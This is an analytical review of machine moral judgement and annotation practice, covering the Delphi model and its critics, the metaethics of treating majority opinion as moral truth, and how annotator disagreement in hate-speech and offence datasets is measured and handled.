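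The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplies fewer than 2% of the examples, but it shows how easily an offence label can become a moral one. Its annotators judged whether posts were rude, toxic or lewd. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into a description of someone saying or posting it, and labelled that act "bad" if the post was offensive or lewd. The label records only how annotators saw the words, but a cancer patient who tells friends on the ward a joke the annotators found offensive may offend nobody and do nothing wrong.

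### How Delphi learned from them

Delphi began as T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model from Google. Some of Delphi's developers had already helped train T5 further on questions about everyday common sense. Jiang and colleagues then trained the resulting model on the Norm Bank to give each act a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

"Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment" claimed that Delphi could generalise well to new situations and showed that machines can learn a human moral sense, though it also described Delphi as biased and inconsistent. The paper reported that Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. "Correct" here mostly means that at least two of three crowd workers found the answer plausible.

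The comparison with GPT-3 also exaggerates Delphi's lead. Delphi's 92.8% is the average of two scores from human raters, while GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of two automatic scores with no examples in its prompt. When GPT-3 had 30 examples in its prompt and human raters judged its answers, it scored 82.8%. Delphi was still clearly better, but by 10 points instead of 33. On the automatic test with three classes, Delphi scored 80.4%, while a program that always chose the most common class would have scored 40.6%.

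Delphi handled some changes of context well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. But it also labelled genocide as okay "if it creates jobs", and torturing a cat as okay if nobody else saw it. It labelled practising the drums as okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30. A model can average above 90% accuracy and still make mistakes that hardly any human annotator would make.

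Jiang and colleagues later trained a second version, Delphi+, on corrections to 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities. They tested both versions on statements such as "women have the right to equal pay", made by combining 38 human rights with 213 identities. Delphi rejected 1.30% of the statements and Delphi+ rejected 0.68%, with almost no change in accuracy on the Norm Bank. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", Delphi rejected only 0.19%. Some of the apparent bias therefore probably arose because Delphi treated "have the right" as a claim about how the world is.

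### Bad for you, forbidden or wrong?

Talat and colleagues criticised the first version of the Delphi paper, and Jiang and colleagues answered some of their objections in a revision. One objection is that many of Delphi's judgements aren't moral. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice. It also said "you shouldn't" drink coffee if you are Mormon, which Talat and colleagues regard as a religious rule. Even "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the speaker wants, what will serve her goals or what the rules require.

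The medical example is fully convincing. Forbes and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They asked workers to sort rules into morality, social norms, advice and plain description, and gave "It's good to take medicine your doctor prescribes" as an example of advice. But they used all four kinds in their own experiments, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe removing any. The revised paper discusses several counterarguments but not this one. Filtering by category would help, although workers could put one rule in several categories.

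The coffee example is weaker. A devout Mormon may sincerely think that breaking a religious commandment is morally wrong, and a measure of people's moral judgements should include hers. But an outsider can say "you shouldn't" merely to report the church's rule, so the same label could record either a moral judgement or a fact about someone else's religion.

Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi judges short texts without their context. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read about them. Jiang and colleagues' best evidence against this objection is that Delphi can use context when someone supplies it. On 259 acts with hand-written variations in context, it was right 88.7% of the time, compared with at most 75.4% for GPT-3.

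This doesn't answer the objection, because Delphi can't detect that an important fact is missing. Suppose a father asks whether it's wrong to read his daughter's messages. A sensible friend would want to know how old she is and why he is worried, but Delphi gives a verdict immediately. The omission matters a great deal if people treat the verdict as a judgement on what this father is about to do, but less if they treat it as a default, like "breaking promises is wrong", that further facts can overturn.

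### Whose judgements, and why combine them?

Talat and colleagues found no good evidence for the first Delphi paper's claim that its moral judgements were diverse. Social Chemistry, the Norm Bank's main source, relied on 137 workers, of whom 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Jiang and colleagues concede in the revision that Delphi mainly reflects the moral views of the United States in this century. Delphi therefore can't be said to represent people in general. A narrow pool can still be good evidence about the population it comes from, but 137 people who passed a qualifying test aren't a representative sample even of Americans.

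A deeper objection is that an average of moral judgements isn't an ethical view. Talat and colleagues recall the crowd at a country fair whose guesses at the weight of an ox averaged very close to the truth. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but they think it is a mistake to treat morality the same way. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and combining those views doesn't make discrimination against them right. Talat and colleagues add that societies improve their ethics through argument and dissent, which a model of existing opinion can't replace.

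They are partly wrong about where the labels came from. They write that three workers voted on each example in the Norm Bank, but according to the revised paper, the workers were voting on Delphi's outputs. The training labels came from the source datasets, and most began as a rule written by one worker. The objection still holds, because a model trained on many people's rules learns whichever judgements are most common.

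Jiang and colleagues reply with a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. A researcher collects many people's judgements about particular cases, looks for patterns and states them as general principles. The judgements may conflict at first, because the method is meant to resolve such conflicts. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should also correct common opinions, and he called this mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium".

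This is a good defence of collecting the judgements, but not of accepting the most common one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these philosophical methods require. In Rawls's method, when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, someone has to decide which to revise. Making common answers more probable through training doesn't involve weighing the reasons for them. So Talat and colleagues are right that an average isn't an ethical view, though it may be useful evidence for someone trying to form one.

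### Reporting opinion or giving a verdict

The two sides disagree most about whether Delphi describes morality or prescribes it. Jiang and colleagues say that they model what people think, without claiming that people ought to think it. Talat and colleagues answer that a moral judgement is inherently a claim about how people ought to act, so a program that produces such judgements creates and reinforces norms. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023), a review of 92 papers on morality in language technology, makes a similar complaint. It lists ETHICS, Social Chemistry, Scruples and Delphi among projects that draw normative judgements from descriptive data when their models judge new situations.

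Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison shows that predicting a moral opinion isn't the same as holding it. A pollster who predicts that a town will vote to ban fox hunting takes no position on the ban, even if nobody has polled that town before. Vida and colleagues' complaint is therefore too broad if it covers every prediction about a new case.

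Delphi's answer to "killing a bear" is "It's wrong". A survey would report who was asked and how their answers were divided, for example that most of a certain group of American workers called it wrong. Jiang and colleagues warn users that the answers are for research only, and oppose using Delphi as a moral authority. It would be clearer to state the population and the size of the majority in every answer.

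Delphi's developers also used it to guide another model's writing. In one experiment, a language model proposed five ways to continue a story, and Delphi's scores determined which one was kept. Human raters found the resulting stories more caring and fair. A later project, which included some of Delphi's developers, used it to steer game-playing agents. In both cases, the developers treated common opinion as a standard to meet, which is a normative decision even if every label is purely descriptive. The objection succeeds against these uses, but not against a model that only predicts what a named group will say.

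Jiang and colleagues faced the same tension when they tested Delphi. They counted it as mistaken whenever it denied that some group had a human right. If Delphi's only job were to predict annotators' opinions, it would be right to deny that homeless people have a certain right whenever most annotators denied it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used prescriptive standards to evaluate what Delphi had learned. This was sensible, but it relied on a moral view that didn't come from the labels.

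### From "most people call it wrong" to "it is wrong"

Suppose a future dataset has none of the practical problems. A large representative sample answers a clear moral question with full context, and most of the sample says that an act is wrong. Whether it follows that the act is wrong depends partly on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Jiang and colleagues avoid choosing between metaethical views because they think their method is useful on any of them. It may be, but each view requires a further premise to conclude from the survey that the act is wrong.

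Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them. A realist can treat each annotator as a fallible witness and hope that the errors cancel out. Jiang and colleagues offer the example of many people guessing the number of marbles in a jar. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows what this hope requires. If each of *n* people (an odd number) independently has a probability *p* of being right about a yes-or-no question, the probability that the majority is right is

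P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A large crowd makes a slight tendency towards truth into near certainty, and does the same for a slight tendency towards error.

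A realist therefore needs a reason to think that people are better than chance on the question and don't share the same mistake. That is plausible when the question is whether it's wrong to torture a cat. It wasn't true of the Kentucky farmer's white neighbours, who shared a prejudice and an economic interest in slavery. Nobody can measure *p* without another way to find out the moral facts.

Relativists believe that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or a person. The step looks easiest on this view because a survey can discover a society's standards, but its members' verdicts on particular acts don't always match those standards. Suppose a society's deepest standards condemn needless suffering, but most of its members accept boiling lobsters alive because they wrongly believe that lobsters can't feel pain. A relativist can say that the majority has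 misapplied its own standards. And if the standards belong to each person separately, a majority's verdict doesn't determine whether an act is wrong by the standards of someone in the minority.

Expressivists believe that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On this view, saying that most annotators call an act wrong reports their attitudes without expressing the speaker's own. A historian can likewise report that most Victorians condemned sex outside marriage without condemning it herself. Someone who decides to disapprove of whatever the majority disapproves of can go from "Most annotators call it wrong" to "It is wrong", but that policy is itself a moral attitude, and nobody has to adopt it because of a survey result.

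None of these views makes a majority's verdict sufficient by itself. Inferring what is true from what most people think works much better for manners, because what counts as rude depends largely on what people in a place take to be rude. If nearly everyone in a town thinks it's rude to greet a stranger with a kiss on the cheek, then it more or less is rude there, whatever the truth about metaethics. Much of the Norm Bank concerns manners, so Delphi's success in predicting those judgements is fairly good evidence about etiquette in the United States, but a poor reason to trust the same inference about slavery or war.

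### When people learn what others think

Condorcet's calculation assumes that people judge independently, but moral judgements are sensitive to what other people think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, the forum behind Scruples. One came from a person who hadn't told their partner about being a millionaire. The researchers collected 54,827 verdicts from the forum. For each dilemma, they measured controversy, the share of verdicts on the less popular side, and group certainty, the share of comments on each side that a language model classified as certain.

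Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. They then saw how controversial the dilemma was, how certain each side was, both, or neither, and judged again. They never saw anyone's arguments. A judgement counted as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, and as strengthened if they kept the verdict and became more confident. The figures for strengthening exclude participants who had already given the highest confidence rating.

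| Information shown | Judgements that weakened | Judgements that strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants were more likely to weaken their judgements when more of the forum disagreed with them. When they saw only certainty, they tended to move towards whichever side was more certain. When they also saw controversy, they still weakened their judgements less if their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect. Participants in the minority were more likely to keep to their judgements if their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues point out that confident allies can help a minority resist pressure, but can also protect a mistaken judgement from correction.

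These changes may be rational, since someone who learns that most people disagree with her has some reason to wonder whether she has missed something. But if annotators can see one another's verdicts, a hundred matching labels may contain much less evidence than a hundred independent judgements. This is a bigger worry for r/AmItheAsshole, where users can read earlier comments before they give a verdict, than for crowd workers who answer alone.

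The experiment also weakens Jiang and colleagues' reply about surveys. They argued that someone can report common moral beliefs without influencing an audience's beliefs or intending to. Chen and colleagues' participants changed their judgements after seeing only a summary of opinion. Delphi's users see even less, since "It's wrong" doesn't show whether annotators would split 95 to 5 or 52 to 48.

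General-purpose language models, which people now ask about their personal conflicts, can hide such splits too. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose which of two people was morally better, and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Each person had done one or two things. The sum of the ratings for two separate acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people who had done both. But every model gave extra credit for extreme virtue. Someone with one heroic act and one minor wrong scored on average 35 points higher than someone with two small kindnesses, although their acts added up to nearly the same total. Under the usual chess formula, a 35-point lead means being chosen about 55% of the time.

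Zhang and colleagues also put five comparisons of this kind to 25 people, who were divided on them. All ten models favoured the same person in each comparison, so a user who asked several of them could easily conclude that the question had an obvious answer.

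## Disagreement among annotators

People disagreed about those five comparisons, but a dataset with only one label per item would hide that. How much this matters depends on why annotators disagree. If one of three annotators clicked the wrong button, outvoting her improves the label. If she understood a comment that the other two misread, outvoting her makes the label worse. If all three understood it but she has different moral views, outvoting her discards part of what a measure of moral judgement should record.

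### Six reasons for a dissenting label

Suppose a local news story reports that the council has moved refugees into a hotel, and someone comments, "Send them back where they came from." When asked whether the comment is hateful, most annotators say yes, but one says no.

| Source of disagreement | Why she might answer no | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She clicked the wrong button | Show her the answer again |
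| Missing context | She sees only the comment and thinks "them" could be faulty scooters | Show her the news story |
| Ambiguous text | The refugees came from a hostel in the next town, and the writer may mean the hostel | Ask every annotator what the comment means |
| Severity threshold | She finds it hostile but reserves "hateful" for threats and slurs | Ask everyone to rank several comments by severity |
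| Knowledge of a community | She doesn't know that people shout this phrase at immigrants' children who were born here | Have someone who has heard it explain |
| Moral values | She knows all this and sees nothing wrong with saying it | See whether her answer survives the other checks |

The reasons for disagreement among annotators overlap. An annotator might reserve "hateful" for the worst comments because she strongly values free speech, in which case her threshold reflects a moral view.

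*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, separates systematic differences between annotators, which a model can learn, from random ones, which it can't. Random differences are common. The survey cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Annotators who are that inconsistent will also disagree with one another, even if they share all the same beliefs.

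Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted disagreements about offensive tweets by causes such as sloppiness, missing context and subjectivity. Xu and Jurgens report that subjectivity was the main cause. But the cause can be hard to identify even with the annotator's help. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, let annotators answer "I do not understand this message", but could not tell from that answer whether the message was unclear or the annotator lacked the knowledge to follow it.

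### Asking the annotators why they disagreed

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) is a dataset of Reddit comments whose annotators reviewed their own disagreements. Three experts labelled 499 English comments, reading each one in its thread. If they found a toxic implication, they answered questions such as whom it concerned and whether it attributed bad behaviour or a bad quality to them.

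In the follow-up, the three annotators revisited 47 comments that they had all judged to have a toxic implication. They looked at one another's answers, corrected their own mistakes and classified the remaining differences. They called a difference "orthogonal" if the answers were all correct, "conditional" if it followed from an earlier difference, and "subjective" if each answer rested on a valid reading of the comment. They called any other difference "disjunct", which usually meant that one annotator rejected another's reading.

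Before these corrections, the three annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. When corrected errors and orthogonal answers were counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, and at most 9% were purely disjunct. Complete descriptions of an implication matched less often, with 4% identical at first and 43% in agreement after the same adjustments.

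One comment criticised President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism and wondered whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, another bad behaviour by Erdoğan, and the third bad behaviour by his government. The comment supports all three descriptions, so a vote between them would have discarded correct answers.

The exercise identified errors fairly well, because people could recognise their own mistakes, and the threads supplied much of the missing context. It was less useful for identifying moral disagreement. "Subjective" usually meant that annotators had interpreted a comment differently, so the category doesn't separate ambiguous text from different values. The analysis also left out comments whose toxicity was disputed, and agreement about toxicity in the English comments was only 0.35 on Fleiss' kappa. To find out whether two people who read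 a comment the same way would judge it differently, Schouten and colleagues would have needed to ask about the annotators' values too.

### Racial and political beliefs

In the first of two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", expressed prejudice against Black people. Five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but attacked nobody's identity. The participants also answered questions about their values and beliefs, including a version of the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

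People who scored higher on that scale tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Conservatives also tended to rate them as less racist than liberals did (−0.44). People with higher scores tended to rate the posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so scores on the scale shared about a third of their variation with ratings of the prejudiced posts and less than 1% with ratings of those in African American English.

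The second study was closer to ordinary dataset building. It used 571 posts from existing collections and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and this time as more offensive too, although some of these posts contained vulgar words.

Earlier work, including a 2019 study that Sap also led, had found that classifiers falsely flag African American English as toxic. Annotators' beliefs may explain part of this error. But Black and white annotators in the first study did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the dialect posts, so recruiting more Black annotators might not have fixed the error.

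The strong correlation for prejudiced posts is partly unsurprising. One of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", which is close to the belief that the scale measures, and someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The result still matters for datasets because it means that some annotators approve of what others condemn, so the majority's label depends on how many of each the researchers happened to recruit.

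People who score high on the racism scale may also have influenced classifiers. Perspective's scores for prejudiced posts correlated at 0.29 with these people's ratings of how racist the posts were, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

### The line between offensive and hateful

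Annotators can condemn the same post and still disagree about how bad it is. Each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain has labels from three crowd workers, who chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) every worker chose either "hate speech" or "offensive".

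In 42.6% of the disputes, workers disagreed only about whether a post was offensive or hateful. That is more than an even share, since each of the three possible pairs of labels would account for at most a third of disputes if they were spread evenly. The other 57.4% were more basic disagreements, in which one worker thought a post was normal and another thought it was offensive or hateful.

HateXplain's workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to test whether disagreements between "hate speech" and "offensive" came from careless reading. For each pair of workers, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different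 labels.

This counts against the idea that one worker overlooked the offending words, but it is weaker evidence that the workers understood those words in the same way. Two people might both highlight "genius" in "Nice work, genius" when only one has noticed the sarcasm. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post aren't enough to separate different thresholds from random variation.

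### Members of the targeted group

If annotators disagree because some of them know more about a community, a natural solution is to ask its members. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to label 6,822 machine-written posts about women and about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three non-members rated how toxic it would be to that group, from 1 to 5. Ratings above 3 counted as toxic.

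Members and non-members labelled 27.5% of the posts differently. Non-members were more likely to call a post toxic overall, especially if it was about women, LGBTQ+ people or Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, they more often missed toxicity that members saw.

GPT-4o had written an earlier comment and a reply for 4,302 of the posts. This context reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. Missing context therefore can't have been the only cause of disagreement, and the invented conversations may have added new causes.

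Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only members see toxicity and "amplified harm" when only non-members do. Both terms imply that the members are right. That is reasonable for the question the researchers asked, because members can consult their own reactions while non-members have to guess at other people's. It would be less clearly reasonable if the question were whether writing the post was wrong, since that can also depend on the writer's reasons, which members don't necessarily know better than anyone else.

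Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another, particularly about reclaimed slurs, which some of them use among themselves to express pride or solidarity. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 annotators labelled texts containing a slur for Black people, gay people or women. Each slur had 100 texts and six to nine annotators, all from a community that had reclaimed it. They said whether a moderation system should report each text as hate speech, first supposing that its writer belonged to the community and then that the writer didn't.

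Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance, ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 when the author was supposedly a member of the group. When the author was an outsider, it was about 0.25 for two of the slurs but slightly worse than chance for the n-word. Some of the disagreement must come from unclear texts. In some, the anti-gay slur was British slang for a cigarette, and in at least one, the slur for women referred to an actual dog. Chance and colleagues also stress that the annotators don't represent their communities, because they came from networks for AI researchers. Even so, the results refute the assumption that any member of a group can supply its view. Xu and Jurgens warn against the same mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of her group, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

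Perspective can't take the author into account, so it in effect scored texts with the n-word as if their authors weren't Black. The average gap between its identity-attack score and the share of annotators who wanted the text reported was 0.42 when the author was Black and 0.14 otherwise.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Majority voting can also go wrong when no annotator has made a mistake. Definitions of hate speech usually combine several conditions. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, collected 98 definitions and worked with experts to sort their elements into eight groups, including the target, content, intention and impact. Suppose three annotators judge a comment using a simpler definition, under which it is hateful only if its author meant to insult and it targets a group.

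| | Meant to insult? | Targets a group? | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Annotators can each apply a definition correctly and still give majority answers that are inconsistent. If a comment counts as hateful when it is both meant to insult and aimed at a group, most annotators may say that it meets the first condition, most that it meets the second, and most that it isn't hateful. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can vote in the same pattern. A team that votes on the conditions and then applies the definition will label the comment hateful, while a team that votes directly on the label won't.

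Choosing between voting on each condition and voting on the conclusion involves a trade-off between missed hate speech and false accusations. Suppose each condition has a right answer, and each annotator independently has an 80% chance of getting it right. If a comment meets both conditions, a single annotator recognises both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a majority of three reaches the right conclusion about 70% of the time. Voting on each condition separately is right 89.6% of the time per condition, and so right about both 80% of the time. But if the comment meets only one condition, voting on the conditions wrongly labels it hateful 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. A team should therefore vote on the conditions if it worries more about missed hate speech, and on the conclusion if it worries more about false accusations.

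The calculation doesn't apply when annotators disagree because of their values, since there may then be no agreed right answer for a majority to approach. It also doesn't help a team that kept only the final vote and can't recover the reasons behind it.

Majority votes can also contradict each other when a rule lists alternatives. Suppose a forum bans racist remarks, threats and obscenity. One annotator sees only a racist remark in a comment, the second only a threat and the third only an obscenity. All three agree that the comment breaks the rule, but a majority rejects each of the three features. ToxiREX has a related difficulty, because an annotator's later answers depend on which implication she had in mind. Schouten and colleagues therefore compared a model's answers to those later questions with individual annotators' answers rather than combined ones.

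### Keeping more than the majority

Some older alternatives to majority voting, which Xu and Jurgens trace to 1979, estimate how reliable each annotator is and infer a single hidden answer. These methods handle careless annotators well, but they also treat an annotator who consistently dissents for a good reason as unreliable.

A second approach trains the classifier on the distribution of labels, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for personal attacks. A third trains it to predict each annotator's answer separately, which also keeps a record of who disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues compared both approaches with training on majority labels, using HateXplain. In the table, accuracy is agreement with the majority label, and confidence is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers on posts that are borderline between offensive and hateful.

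| Trained on | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Distributions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Individual annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Neither alternative matched the majority better on disputed posts, but both were less confident in their mistakes. This is an improvement because an operator can send uncertain cases to a human moderator. The accuracy figures are also a slightly unfair test of methods meant to represent more than the majority, since a model that agrees with one annotator against two is counted as wrong regardless of who is right. The third model also averaged its predictions for 106 annotators into one answer, which lost much of what it had learned about them individually.

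Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, ran a similar comparison on 6,731 Arabic comments from YouTube. The comments were in three dialects (Egyptian, Moroccan and Saudi), and three people who had grown up speaking the relevant dialect judged whether each one was sexist. Models trained on label distributions matched the annotators more closely on disputed comments but less closely on unanimous ones. Neither alternative reliably identified which comments people would dispute.

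Three labels per comment may be too few to learn how much people disagree about it. If half of a population would call a comment sexist, three people drawn at random will all give the same answer a quarter of the time. Many deeply divisive comments will therefore have unanimous labels in the training data.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose whose views count by setting the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly fills the jury with annotators drawn from the dataset and predicts how each would judge a new comment. It averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

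The make-up of the jury can decide whether a comment is removed. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the female annotators in the dataset would call a comment toxic, but only 30% of the male annotators. If half the jurors are women, an average of 55% of the jury would call it toxic. If only a quarter are women, the average falls to 42.5%. Under majority rule, the first jury would typically remove the comment and the second would leave it up.

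Majority voting also involves a choice about whose judgements count, but that choice depends on who signed up to do the labelling. With jury learning, someone has to choose the jury openly, though the method doesn't establish which jury is right. It also needs information about annotators that many datasets, including HateXplain, lack, and the jurors' votes are only predictions. Drawing individual annotators as jurors at least avoids assuming that all women, for example, share the same view.

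The best way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Majority voting is adequate when annotators make independent mistakes. When they disagree because context is missing, the remedy is to improve the material rather than the statistical method. If a dataset is meant to record a population's moral judgements, the distribution of labels is closer to what its users want to know than the majority label, provided that the annotators represent the population and answered a moral question.

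### Being offended and being wronged

Cercas Curry and colleagues, who want hate and offence labelled separately, object to treating every annotator's view as valid because that gives equal standing to every position on racism and sexism. They think whether a remark expresses a sexist stereotype depends on the culture it is made in, so an annotator who sees no stereotype in the claim that women are naturally more nurturing than men has missed something. Researchers who record his answer as one more perspective are mistaking his lack of offence for a sign that nothing is wrong with the claim.

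They add that annotators may fail to recognise prejudice they have never experienced. In a study they cite, white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. If only a minority of annotators has the relevant experience, their answers and the majority's shouldn't count equally.

Sap and colleagues' results support the objection. People who deny that racial inequality exists are poor judges of whether a post is racist, and averaging their ratings with everyone else's doesn't make the result fairer.

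However, researchers can record a view without endorsing it. Sap and colleagues could tell which annotators gave lower ratings only because they had kept every rating along with the rater's beliefs. Röttger and colleagues point out that collecting annotators' own views can help identify which items are more subjective. Jury learning, the method Gordon and colleagues propose, doesn't require equal weights either. Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves describe Gordon and colleagues as trying to pick out the "correct" minority perspectives.

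The confusion that Cercas Curry and colleagues describe also comes mainly from the question annotators are asked. A team that follows their advice and asks about offence and stereotypes separately can still keep everyone's answers to both. They concede that norms have fuzzy borders, and that it is probably impossible to recruit people who recognise every instance of prejudice, or even to know what characteristics such people would have. If so, a team that discards dissenting answers at the start may discard those of the competent annotators.

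## Culture and moral values in ratings of offence

Developers often use one toxicity classifier in dozens of countries, although annotators have even more to disagree about across countries than within one. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues tested whether moral values explain these disagreements. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive comments were and then to answer questions about their own moral values.

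For the D3CODE dataset, Davani and colleagues asked each participant to rate 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the comments were harmless, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and served as a check. The researchers excluded anyone who failed it. The other 35 came from a pool of 4,554 comments that Jigsaw had collected for its competitions. At least three people in each of eight world regions rated every comment. Half the participants saw a note that defined extremely offensive language as profanity or very rude language meant to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness.

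Half the comments in the pool were likely to divide people, judging by the answers of Jigsaw's original annotators. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. This selection probably produced more disagreement than a random sample of comments would have.

### Moral foundations theory

The questions about moral values came from a 36-item questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, moral judgements draw on several kinds of intuition. People everywhere can have all of them, but cultures and individuals weight them differently. The questionnaire scores each person from 1 to 5 on each of six foundations. The comments in the table are invented examples of what might offend someone with a high score.

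| Foundation | What it concerns | A comment that might offend |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others emotional and physical pain | "I hope she cries herself to sleep." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Cleaners shouldn't get a vote." |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match what people contribute | "He slept through the project, so give him your bonus." |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | "I'd sell this country for a free lunch." |
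| Authority | Deference to legitimate leaders and to tradition | "Only a fool listens to his father." |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation | "I wipe my boots on your holy book." |

One objection to the theory is that some of these foundations may be forms of concern about harm. Someone who condemns wiping boots on a holy book may think it hurts believers or endangers the soul of the person who does it. Gray, Schein and Ward's finding that people perceive victims in supposedly harmless wrongs supports this view. If this view is right, a high purity score may reflect which harms a person perceives rather than a separate kind of moral concern.

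Another objection is that the list is somewhat arbitrary. Oliver Scott Curry's rival theory, Morality as Cooperation, derives seven rules from the recurring problems that people have to solve to live together. The rules include helping one's family, returning favours and respecting other people's property. They also cover loyalty and deference, but none is specifically about purity. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that using a different theory of morality could have changed their findings.

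The questionnaire also has the usual weakness of self-report. A man can strongly agree that people should be kind and see nothing unkind in the jokes he makes about his wife. The scores can still predict how people rate comments, and these objections matter more for explaining why they do.

### Regions, countries and individuals

Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest, at 0.80, in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The scale evidently starts at 0, so people in every region found the typical comment only mildly offensive. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or socioeconomic status.

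The highest and lowest regions differ by 0.39, which is less than a third of the standard deviation of ratings within either one. Where an annotator lives is therefore a weak predictor of how she will rate a comment. Differences between individual annotators accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. The rest came from differences between the comments and from other factors that affected particular ratings.

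Giving people a definition slightly reduced the differences between regions but didn't remove them. This is unsurprising, because the definition covered only the top of the scale and used words like "rude" and "vulgar", which people also interpret differently. Röttger and colleagues got a similar result with a one-sentence definition of hate speech.

### How strongly moral values predict the ratings

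Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether moral values explained the regional differences in ratings. This method estimates how much of the association between two variables runs through a third. Ratings and moral scores both differed between regions, but in this analysis only the scores for care and purity accounted for part of the regional differences in ratings. The mediated effects were small, with absolute values of 0.034 for care and 0.007 for purity.

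The researchers then split each person's score into her country's average and her distance from that average. The table shows how much the offence rating changed with a one-point increase in each part.

| | One point above the country's average | One point more in the country's average |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.14 | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Purity | 0.05 | 0.05 (not significant) |

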